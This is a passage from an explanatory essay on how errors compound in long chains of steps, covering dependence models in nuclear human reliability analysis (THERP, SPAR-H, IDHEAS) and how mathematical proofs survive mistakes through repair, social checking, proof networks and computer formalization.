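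The five levels have a weak empirical basis. Choosing high rather than moderate dependence more than triples the joint probability in the table, and the choice is a matter of judgement. Ahn, Heo and colleagues, in *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis*, list this subjectivity as a limitation of methods based on THERP. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, try to give the formulas a stronger empirical basis.

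The formulas also have a mathematical flaw when the two error rates differ. If the first person errs 1% of the time and the second 0.1%, high dependence implies that the second copies the first in half of all cases. The second person's overall error rate then rises to 0.55%, more than five times the rate the analyst started with. At complete dependence, it rises to 1%. The formulas do not cover negative dependence, where one person's failure makes the next more careful, and Bell and Swain tell analysts to estimate such cases directly.

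### Floors on very small probabilities

The calculated probability that several human actions all fail can still be extremely low. If four actions each fail 1% of the time, all four fail once in 100 million times if the failures are independent, and about once in 475,000 times if each has a low dependence on the one before. Nobody has watched crews for long enough to check such figures. When the calculated probability is this low, something the analyst left out, such as a sudden illness in the control room, may be more likely than the failures in the model.

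Many analysts therefore set a minimum for the joint probability. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* suggests about one in 100,000. The step-by-step guide to SPAR-H, a simplified method used by the NRC, adopts the same figure and justifies it partly by the rate of cardiac death. EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, proposes minimum values for dependent failures of one in 10,000, one in 100,000 or one in a million, depending on the circumstances.

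These floors guard against overconfidence, but little objective evidence supports any particular value. They can also distort an assessment, since two sets of actions may get the same probability even though the same tired crew performs one and different people perform the other many hours apart. The floor also applies separately to each combination of failures. If an analyst lists ten combinations that could each cause the same accident, and raises each to one in 100,000, the total can reach one in 10,000. Splitting them into more combinations would raise the total further, even though nothing at the plant had changed.

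### Predictions and simulator crews

The International HRA Empirical Study compared the methods with the performance of real operators. According to the NRC, teams of analysts used different methods to predict how well crews would perform specified actions. Fourteen licensed crews then carried out the actions in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and an independent group compared the results with the predictions. The analysts did not see the crews' results before making their predictions.

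The NRC reports that the study's later phases covered 13 actions. Nine involved accidents in which a steam generator tube breaks and reactor water leaks into the steam system. The other four involved accidents in which the steam generators lose their water supply.

*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that human reliability analysis methods underestimated failure in one accident scenario and overestimated it in another, and that their results spanned nearly three orders of magnitude. The quality of an analysis depended largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods gave little clear guidance on how to study a scenario. Crews also responded differently to the same situation, whereas most methods predict the performance of an average crew.

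In most cases only one team had used each method, so a bad prediction could have come from either the method or the team. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up that used crews on a training simulator at an American plant. At least two teams applied each method, which helps to separate the two causes (Liao, *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance*). The teams also kept diaries, which showed that they had spent very different amounts of time on the work.

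Fourteen crews are enough to show that analysts using a method have rated a hard action as easy, but too few to check a small probability. If an action fails 1% of the time, all 14 crews will succeed in 87% of such experiments. If all 14 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Joint failures are even harder to test. Two checkers with 1% error rates and high dependence fail together about once in 200 times, so 14 trials would show no joint failure 93% of the time. The studies are therefore a better test of how well analysts understand difficult scenarios than of THERP's levels of dependence.

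### Can human action be divided into tasks?

Some critics think better estimates of error rates would not solve the problem. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel argued in the 1990s that how people act depends mainly on the situation they are in, so an error rate for an isolated action means little. On this view, decomposition appealed to engineers because it let them treat an operator like a pump or a valve. But operators pursue goals, so they may skip a step they consider unnecessary, change the order, or do something that is not in the procedure.

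Diagnosis is the hardest case for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). At Three Mile Island, the operators believed that the reactor's cooling system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The system was in fact losing water. A crew with a mistaken picture of an accident can carry out every step accurately and still make things worse. An analysis that multiplies the chances of slips in separate steps will miss this, because one wrong belief affects many steps.

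Swain and his colleagues had partly anticipated these objections. Bell and Swain warn analysts not to treat human actions as isolated, and they define a task as whatever the operator sees as a unit, as with the ten valves. The Handbook has a separate model for diagnosis, which estimates the performance of the whole control-room team from the time available. Bell and Swain say that their models "have not been validated in the strictest sense of the word", and tell analysts to use better data where they can find it.

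Even a rough estimate of human error is better than none, because a risk assessment that leaves out human error treats it as impossible. Decomposition also shows what to change. Plant staff could not have learned from the overall failure rate of 7.3% alone that the pressure chart and the graph were the main problems.

I find these replies convincing for a crew that has understood the accident and is working through a list, but much less so for a crew that may have misunderstood it. The simulator studies support the critics to some extent, since so much depended on how well the analysts understood the scenario. MERMOS, a method developed by the French electricity company EDF, takes this criticism as its starting point. Analysts using it look for ways the crew, its procedures and its instruments could together fail at a mission, instead of adding up slips by individuals. But they still have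 to judge how likely each way of failing is, and they assume a minimum failure probability of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

### What newer guidance changed

SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005, replaced the Handbook's many tables with two starting error rates, 1% for diagnosis and 0.1% for action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight conditions, including stress, training and the time available. This method is quicker and covers diagnosis explicitly. SPAR-H kept THERP's five levels of dependence, but the analyst can also represent some dependence through the conditions, for example by raising the error rate for every action affected by poor training.

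The NRC's newer family of methods is called IDHEAS. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, trace it to a 2006 request for either a single model that the agency could use or guidance on when to use which model. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, turned the general methodology into a tool for analysts. The tool divides a task into detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating with other teams. The analyst still multiplies the success rates of the steps, but the steps differ from those in earlier methods.

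IDHEAS made a bigger change to how dependence is assessed. According to slides from the NRC, its dependence model, IDHEAS-DEP, replaces THERP's five levels with an assessment of how one failure would change the situation in which people attempt the next action. The failure may leave less time, the two actions may need the same people or equipment, or a mistaken idea may carry over from one to the other. To find such links, the analyst checks whether the actions share a system, location, procedure or personnel, and whether they occur close together in time.

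Under the NRC's guidance, the analyst first decides whether the two failures are independent, completely dependent or something in between. For cases in between, a quick screening gives a rough value, while a detailed analysis recalculates the second action's error rate under the changed conditions. If the first failure leaves a crew with five minutes instead of thirty, the analyst must state this and estimate its effect, whereas in THERP the analyst could simply choose "moderate" dependence. The estimate may still be poor, but other people can see its assumptions and dispute them.

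In a notice titled *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), the NRC asked for public comments on the IDHEAS-DEP guidance by 26 January 2026.

In 2025, EPRI released the final version of its own new method for dependence between human errors. When a single misunderstanding could cause all the failures in a group, the method lets the analyst use the lowest of their separate probabilities of cognitive failure as the probability that they all happen. For three actions with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 5%, this gives 1%, whereas multiplying them would give 0.001%. 1% is the highest value possible, because all three failures can't happen together more often than the rarest one happens.

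## Long mathematical proofs that survive their errors

If a single step of a mathematical proof is false, the conclusion no longer follows. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume argued that a proof gives us only probability, because the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. His example was a long sum, which anyone can break down into additions of two numbers. If each small addition were certain, the total would be too. But nobody is certain of the total of a long account, so the small additions can't be quite certain either.

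Hume's second step was much weaker. He argued that once we have judged how reliable we are, we must doubt that judgement, then doubt the doubt, and so on until no belief remains. *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a paper on Hume's argument, quotes the philosopher David Stove's verdict that it was "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Endless doubts need not destroy a belief, because endless reductions can leave most of a quantity intact. If the first doubt removes 1% of our confidence and each later one removes a tenth of the previous percentage, 98.9% survives. Doubt about our own reliability can even raise the estimate. Someone sure of making an average of one error per 1,000 steps should expect 37% of 1,000-step proofs to be flawless. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 errors per 1,000 steps, the figure is 41%.

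*Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2020) describes a standard view that a proof is correct only if someone could expand it into a formal derivation, a chain of small inferences from axioms by fixed rules. Even a simple result about whole numbers can require thousands of inferences. A reader who misjudges 1% of them has less than a 2% chance of judging 400 in a row correctly. Ordinary proofs also leave out most of these steps and rely on earlier papers that may contain errors. Yet few theorems that mathematicians have accepted and used for years turn out to be false.

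Hume had noticed some of the reasons. He wrote that a mathematician grows more confident in his proof each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends and then the learned world approve it. Similarly, merchants structure their accounts to make them more reliable than the accountant's skill alone would.

### How many proofs contain errors?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often published proofs contain errors. In *Type inference in mathematics* (2011), Avigad described the literature as full of misstatements, gaps, overlooked cases and missing hypotheses. According to *Constructive Analysis in the Agda Proof Assistant* (2022), minor errors are common and usually easy to fix, while severe ones are relatively uncommon. Both are informed impressions from people who write proofs that computers can check, but neither includes a count.

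One of the few error counts covers a single mathematician, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be* reports that he had two known errors in about 60 papers. Even if those papers were a random sample of mathematics, two in 60 would be compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 12%. The count also leaves out small slips and errors that nobody has found.

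More errors may go undiscovered than are found. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, cite the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year. Later work contradicted some of these and cast doubt on others, but mathematicians ignored most of them, so any errors in those proofs were unlikely to be found. Failures are easy to find in a field that gets more attention. De Millo and colleagues reprint the footnotes to a short history of results in set theory, and four of those footnotes concern earlier claims that had failed or looked unsound.

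### Three different questions

Calling a proof correct can mean that every line is right, that mathematicians can repair the proof, or that the theorem is true. These can have very different probabilities. For illustration, suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of error, and mathematicians can repair 95% of errors without disturbing the rest of the argument. Suppose also that when they can't repair a proof, its theorem is still true 80% of the time.

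| Question | Chance that the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Is every line right? | 36.8% |
| Is the proof right after local repairs, if it needs any? | 95.1% |
| Is the theorem true? | 99.0% |

The multiplication model still applies, but for the second question only one error in 20 counts, so the relevant error rate is 0.005% per step. In the terms used for decomposition trees, most errors are recoverable, although other people make the repairs, often after publication. The result is sensitive to the share of errors that can be repaired. If mathematicians could repair only half of the errors, the proof would survive 60.6% of the time.

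Repair alone can't protect a long chain of papers. If a theorem depends on 20 such proofs, the chance that none contains an unrepairable error falls back to 37%. The chance that all 20 theorems are true is 82%, which is still lower than most mathematicians would expect for established results. So either unrepairable errors are rarer than in this example, or mathematicians find most of them before building 20 papers on them.

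The remaining uncertainty matters when someone uses a proof to rule out a disaster. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* treats the unreliability of proofs as a limit on how confident we can be in any belief. If one proof in a hundred has a fatal flaw, a proof that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening can't by itself justify putting the odds that low. Nuclear analysts set a minimum for very small probability estimates for the same reason.

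### Errors with different endings

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and checking the manuscript exposed a gap a few months later. Wiles closed it in September 1994, with help from his former student Richard Taylor, by returning to an approach he had abandoned. (*Constructive Analysis in the Agda Proof Assistant* gives the repair time as years, but it was about one year.) Much of the original argument survived, but this was hardly a local repair, since one of the few people who could fix the proof needed a year and a new idea. Whether an error can be repaired depends on who is trying and how long they are willing to spend.

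Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, could not be saved in this way. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kempe left one country uncoloured and tried to free up a colour for it by swapping two colours throughout part of the map. If the country had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Each is safe alone, but making both can give two neighbouring countries the same colour. Percy Heawood found this mistake eleven years later and used the sound part of Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough. The theorem was true, but it had no accepted proof until 1976, when, as Nautilus recounts, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer.

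In the lecture slides *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) describes another true result with a bad proof. Spencer Bloch's 1986 paper on algebraic geometry had a mistake in the proof of its first lemma, on which almost all of the paper's claims depended. A new proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages. It became public only in 1993 and took many more years to gain acceptance.

Voevodsky's own first known error was more serious, because the lemma itself, in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, was false. He discovered the mistake in 1999–2000, when the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes on his lectures and checked every step. Voevodsky then proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which turned out to be enough for every application, so the results that had relied on the false lemma still held.

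Voevodsky's second error invalidated the main theorem of a paper. Around 1990, he and Mikhail Kapranov published a proof that a certain strict kind of algebraic structure can represent any shape, if we don't distinguish between shapes that deform into one another. In 1998, Carlos Simpson argued in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that no such structure correctly represents even a simplified version of the ordinary sphere. Voevodsky did not accept this until 2013. He told Nautilus that he and Kapranov had proved the claim in all the difficult cases but had never checked the simple case, where it was false.

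Simpson had shown that the theorem was false without locating the mistake in its proof. Nineteen years later, *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) reported that mathematicians largely sided with Simpson but still did not know where the mistake was. This is like the obfuscated arguments in debate, where both sides know there must be a flaw but can't find it. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) traces the main problem to diagrams for combining higher-dimensional pieces, which are more complicated than Kapranov and Voevodsky had thought. Some of their work was sound in substance, since *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) proves a version of the first half of their argument by other means.

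### Checking by readers

De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which the written proof is only one step. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. Readers who believe the result restate it in their own terms, generalise it, apply it in other fields and find new proofs of it. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of one law about prime numbers, and others have brought the total to more than fifty.

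This process can settle a dispute even when nobody finds the error. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and each had every reason to look for a mistake in the other's, but neither found one. A third group then produced another proof of the American result. Mathematicians gave more weight to that result because two proofs now supported it, although they still could not say what was wrong with the Japanese proof.

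Voevodsky's false lemma is harder for this account to explain. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their work without noticing the mistake. If each reader had an independent 10% chance of catching it, 50 readers would all have missed it only 0.5% of the time. But readers influence one another. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks similar to arguments they know to be correct. That makes the number of readers a poor guide to how many people checked the proof.

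Repeated use also tests a lemma less well than it seems to. Suppose a lemma has a 5% chance of being false, and that a false lemma would produce a visible contradiction in 5% of its applications. If 60 independent applications produce no contradiction, the chance that the lemma is false drops to about 0.24%. But all the applications of Voevodsky's lemma needed only the weaker statement, which was true, so no number of them would have produced a contradiction. They gave good evidence that the results people needed were true, but hardly any that the lemma was.

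The theorem with Kapranov escaped this test for another reason. After Simpson's paper, other mathematicians doubted the result and stopped using it, which kept a false theorem from spreading but also removed most of the pressure to find the mistake. Nobody pushed Voevodsky and Kapranov to resolve the contradiction. Voevodsky blamed this partly on trust in reputations, since both men were well known by then.

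Selection therefore explains part of the puzzle. Mathematicians tend to accept theorems that have survived scrutiny and quietly drop the doubtful ones, so accepted theorems are more reliable than published ones. They also tend to choose statements that already look true. Before 1993, people had tested Fermat's Last Theorem on enormous numbers of cases, and before the four-colour theorem was proved, nobody had drawn a map that needed five colours. Both theorems were likely to be true whether or not the latest proof worked. Their survival is good evidence about how mathematicians choose conjectures, but much weaker evidence about how often the steps in a proof are right.

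### Ideas and structure

William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about ideas, not because they check formal arguments. In a passage quoted in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, he gave the example of Wiles's proof, which experts quickly came to believe was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The gap in the proof was still open when Thurston published this, and the experts turned out to be right about the theorem and most of the method.

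The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares understanding a proof to reaching a viewpoint. He writes that mathematicians who have reached it are describing what they see, "not multiplying out probabilities of an oversight in each step", and could discard some of the steps that took them there.

If this is right, the errors in a written proof matter less, because the text is a guide to an idea that readers can check in other ways. A reader who understands why a theorem holds can replace a faulty step without knowing in advance which step is faulty. But even expert mathematicians can feel certain and be wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky understood their subject very well and had considered an objection similar to Simpson's, but they wrongly convinced each other that it did not apply.

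Thurston was also defending his own work against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised intuitive and speculative mathematics and used his research on three-dimensional shapes as an example. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), Thurston never fully published the proof in question, and readers of his essay often forget this context. In their response, Jaffe and Quinn praised his account of how people understand mathematics, but objected that he had avoided the question of what mathematicians should publish and claim. Experts may share an understanding that makes a proof convincing to them, but an outsider who has only the text can't test it.

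Avigad tries to explain how the written argument itself can tolerate mistakes. He compares proofs to engineered objects, which have to work despite small defects. Dividing a proof into lemmas is one way to achieve this. A later step relies on a lemma's statement, not its proof, so a mathematician can often repair the proof of one lemma and leave everything else alone. The 30 pages that replaced Bloch's paragraph are an extreme case. Division into lemmas didn't make that repair easy, but mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove because of it.

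Mathematicians also like to state lemmas as generally as possible. A stronger claim is more likely to be false, but Avigad explains that it is also easier to test, since a reader can look for a counterexample without following the rest of the proof. Stating lemmas this way also leads to a common kind of harmless error, in which an author forgets a condition and so claims too much, but the condition holds in the case at hand and the proof still works. Voevodsky's lemma claimed more than was true and more than he needed, although finding the right replacement took more work than adding a forgotten condition.

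A third protection is to make errors obvious. Avigad recalls a talk in which the mathematician Jon Borwein showed a computer's negative answer to a complicated sum of nonnegative terms. Borwein considered this a good feature of the software, because people tend to accept a wrong answer that looks plausible. Large errors are easier to catch than small ones, as in a decomposition tree.

A result is also more likely to hold if several arguments support it. If three independent arguments each have a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64. But arguments by the same author, or in the same tradition, may share a mistaken assumption, which would make the chance that all three fail higher than that.

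Avigad uses these observations to defend the standard view, because they show how an ordinary proof can be good evidence that a formal derivation exists. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, accepts the observations but denies that they support this view. He thinks they are what its critics had been waiting for. They disagree about what makes a proof correct, but lemmas, examples and alternative routes could reduce the damage from errors on either account.

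### Networks of claims

In *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) model some of these ideas mathematically. They represent a proof as a network in which each claim is linked to the claims it depends on and to those that depend on it. A reader believes or disbelieves each claim, revisits the claims repeatedly, and tends each time to bring the claim into line with its neighbours. Belief can therefore spread up from the axioms and down from the conclusion, since a plausible consequence makes a reader more willing to accept the claim behind it.

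The strength of a link depends on an error rate ε, the fraction of the time that a claim with one neighbour disagrees with it. If a claim has several neighbours, they act like votes. With ε = 1% and three neighbours that the reader believes, the odds in favour of the claim are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. The same formula applies to MAKER's voting with a lead of three.

Along a single chain of claims, influence fades as it does along von Neumann's noisy wires. But the number of routes between two claims can grow with the distance between them. If it grows fast enough to offset the loss along each route, belief spreads through the whole network. A small drop in ε can then move the reader from doubt to near certainty, which Viteri and DeDeo call an epistemic phase transition. This transition can't happen in a simple chain, or in tree-like networks that a few cuts would break apart.

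The networks come from 48 proofs written in Coq, a program that checks proofs, and from five human-written texts. The table gives the reader's belief in the final theorem when ε is 1%. The multiplication model's figures assume that the theorem needs every claim in the network, which is too strict for whole books like Euclid's *Elements*.

| Proof | Claims | Multiplication model | Belief in the network model |
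|---|---|---|---|
| Orlik and Strauch, a result in group theory | 61 | 54% | 95.1% |
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 24% | 94.1% |
| Herstein, *Topics in Algebra* | 280 | 6% | 95.7% |
| Euclid, *Elements* | 475 | 0.8% | over 99.9% |
| Greatest common divisor algorithm (Coq) | 10,792 | about 0 | 93.2% |
| Four-colour theorem (Coq) | 12,407 | about 0 | 98.9% |

In 21 of the 48 Coq proofs, belief in the theorem was above 99.9%, although the reader trusted each link only 99%. Viteri and DeDeo found that most claims support only a few others, but some support hundreds of times more than average. These heavily used claims create many of the extra routes. Wiles's network has fewer of them, partly because he didn't cite common results every time he used them. His lower score may therefore reflect how mathematicians write more than how convincing his proof is.

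The model explains how a reader could become certain, but not why the reader would be right. In a valid deduction, one false premise is enough to remove the support for a conclusion, even if the other premises are true. In the model, a claim with two neighbours the reader believes and one the reader rejects still gets 99% belief, because the believed neighbours outnumber the rejected ones by one. The model uses a majority vote where a proof needs every premise to be true, and much of its robustness comes from that substitution.

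Viteri and DeDeo accept that their model describes belief rather than truth. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, an earlier version of the paper, they note that a theorem with a logical error could have many reasonable consequences and convince mathematicians in the same way. Disbelief spreads through a network as easily as belief, though tightly linked groups of claims can limit its spread. They suggest that unrepairable errors might give a proof a different network structure, but testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs, which could start with Kempe's.

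That version also included Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of philosophy written in the style of Euclid. The final belief for the *Ethics* was 90.6%, close to the figure for Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Few philosophers would say Spinoza's arguments are nearly as secure as that proof. The later version leaves out the *Ethics* and adds two mathematical texts.

Networks offer a simpler and safer benefit when a theorem has two complete and independent lines of support. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a single line of 100 steps fails 9.5% of the time. Two separate lines of 50 steps, each sufficient on its own, both fail only 0.24% of the time. Unlike voting between neighbouring claims, this improves the chance that the theorem has a valid proof. But most of the links in these networks are premises that the argument needs rather than alternatives to one another.

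### Checking by computer

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a program, called a proof assistant, check every inference. Such programs can verify proofs that are far too long for a careful reader to check. Euclid's *Elements*, formalized in the proof assistant Coq, has nearly 400 steps for every numbered claim in the original.

Mathematicians have formalized some very long proofs, including the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups and Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. Avigad reports that they sometimes find minor errors and omissions, which they correct as they go. They usually start out confident that a formal proof is possible and wonder mainly how long it will take.

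A later case involved a faulty lemma rather than a slip in presentation. The lemma was in a standard 1960s account of divided powers, an algebraic theory that much later work uses. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, described the error in 2024, after two colleagues found it while formalizing the theory. The later work survived because another proof of the result they needed was already in print. The error had lasted for decades, but the repair was short once somebody knew where to look.

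These findings suggest that many errors are repairable, but they don't provide an error rate. People prefer to formalize famous theorems that they already believe, and a list of completed formal proofs can't include a false theorem. The people formalizing a theorem may also choose a newer and cleaner proof than the original, or fix small mistakes without recording them. A better estimate would come from picking published papers at random, trying to formalize the proofs as written, and recording every correction and how long it took. It would also have to include abandoned attempts, since those papers may contain the worst errors.

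*Accepted proofs* (2023) questions whether formalization deserves so much trust. Formal proofs are more fragile than informal ones, because a tiny mistake can stop them from working, and the same argument may have many formal versions. If a proof counts only once someone has formalized it, a major result by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze became a theorem only when Lean accepted it, which seems absurd. This is a good objection to defining correctness by what a computer has checked. It is a less persuasive objection to the reliability of formal proofs, because their fragility also makes the proof checker reject proofs that contain mistakes.

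The program can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A definition may leave out a case or include one that its author didn't intend, and the program will then correctly verify the wrong theorem. Formalization does leave people with far less to check, a small number of definitions instead of thousands of inferences. If readers misjudge one definition in a thousand and a theorem depends on 50 definitions, the formal statement has the intended meaning about 95% of the time. Readers' mistakes may also be correlated, because they learned the subject from the same books.
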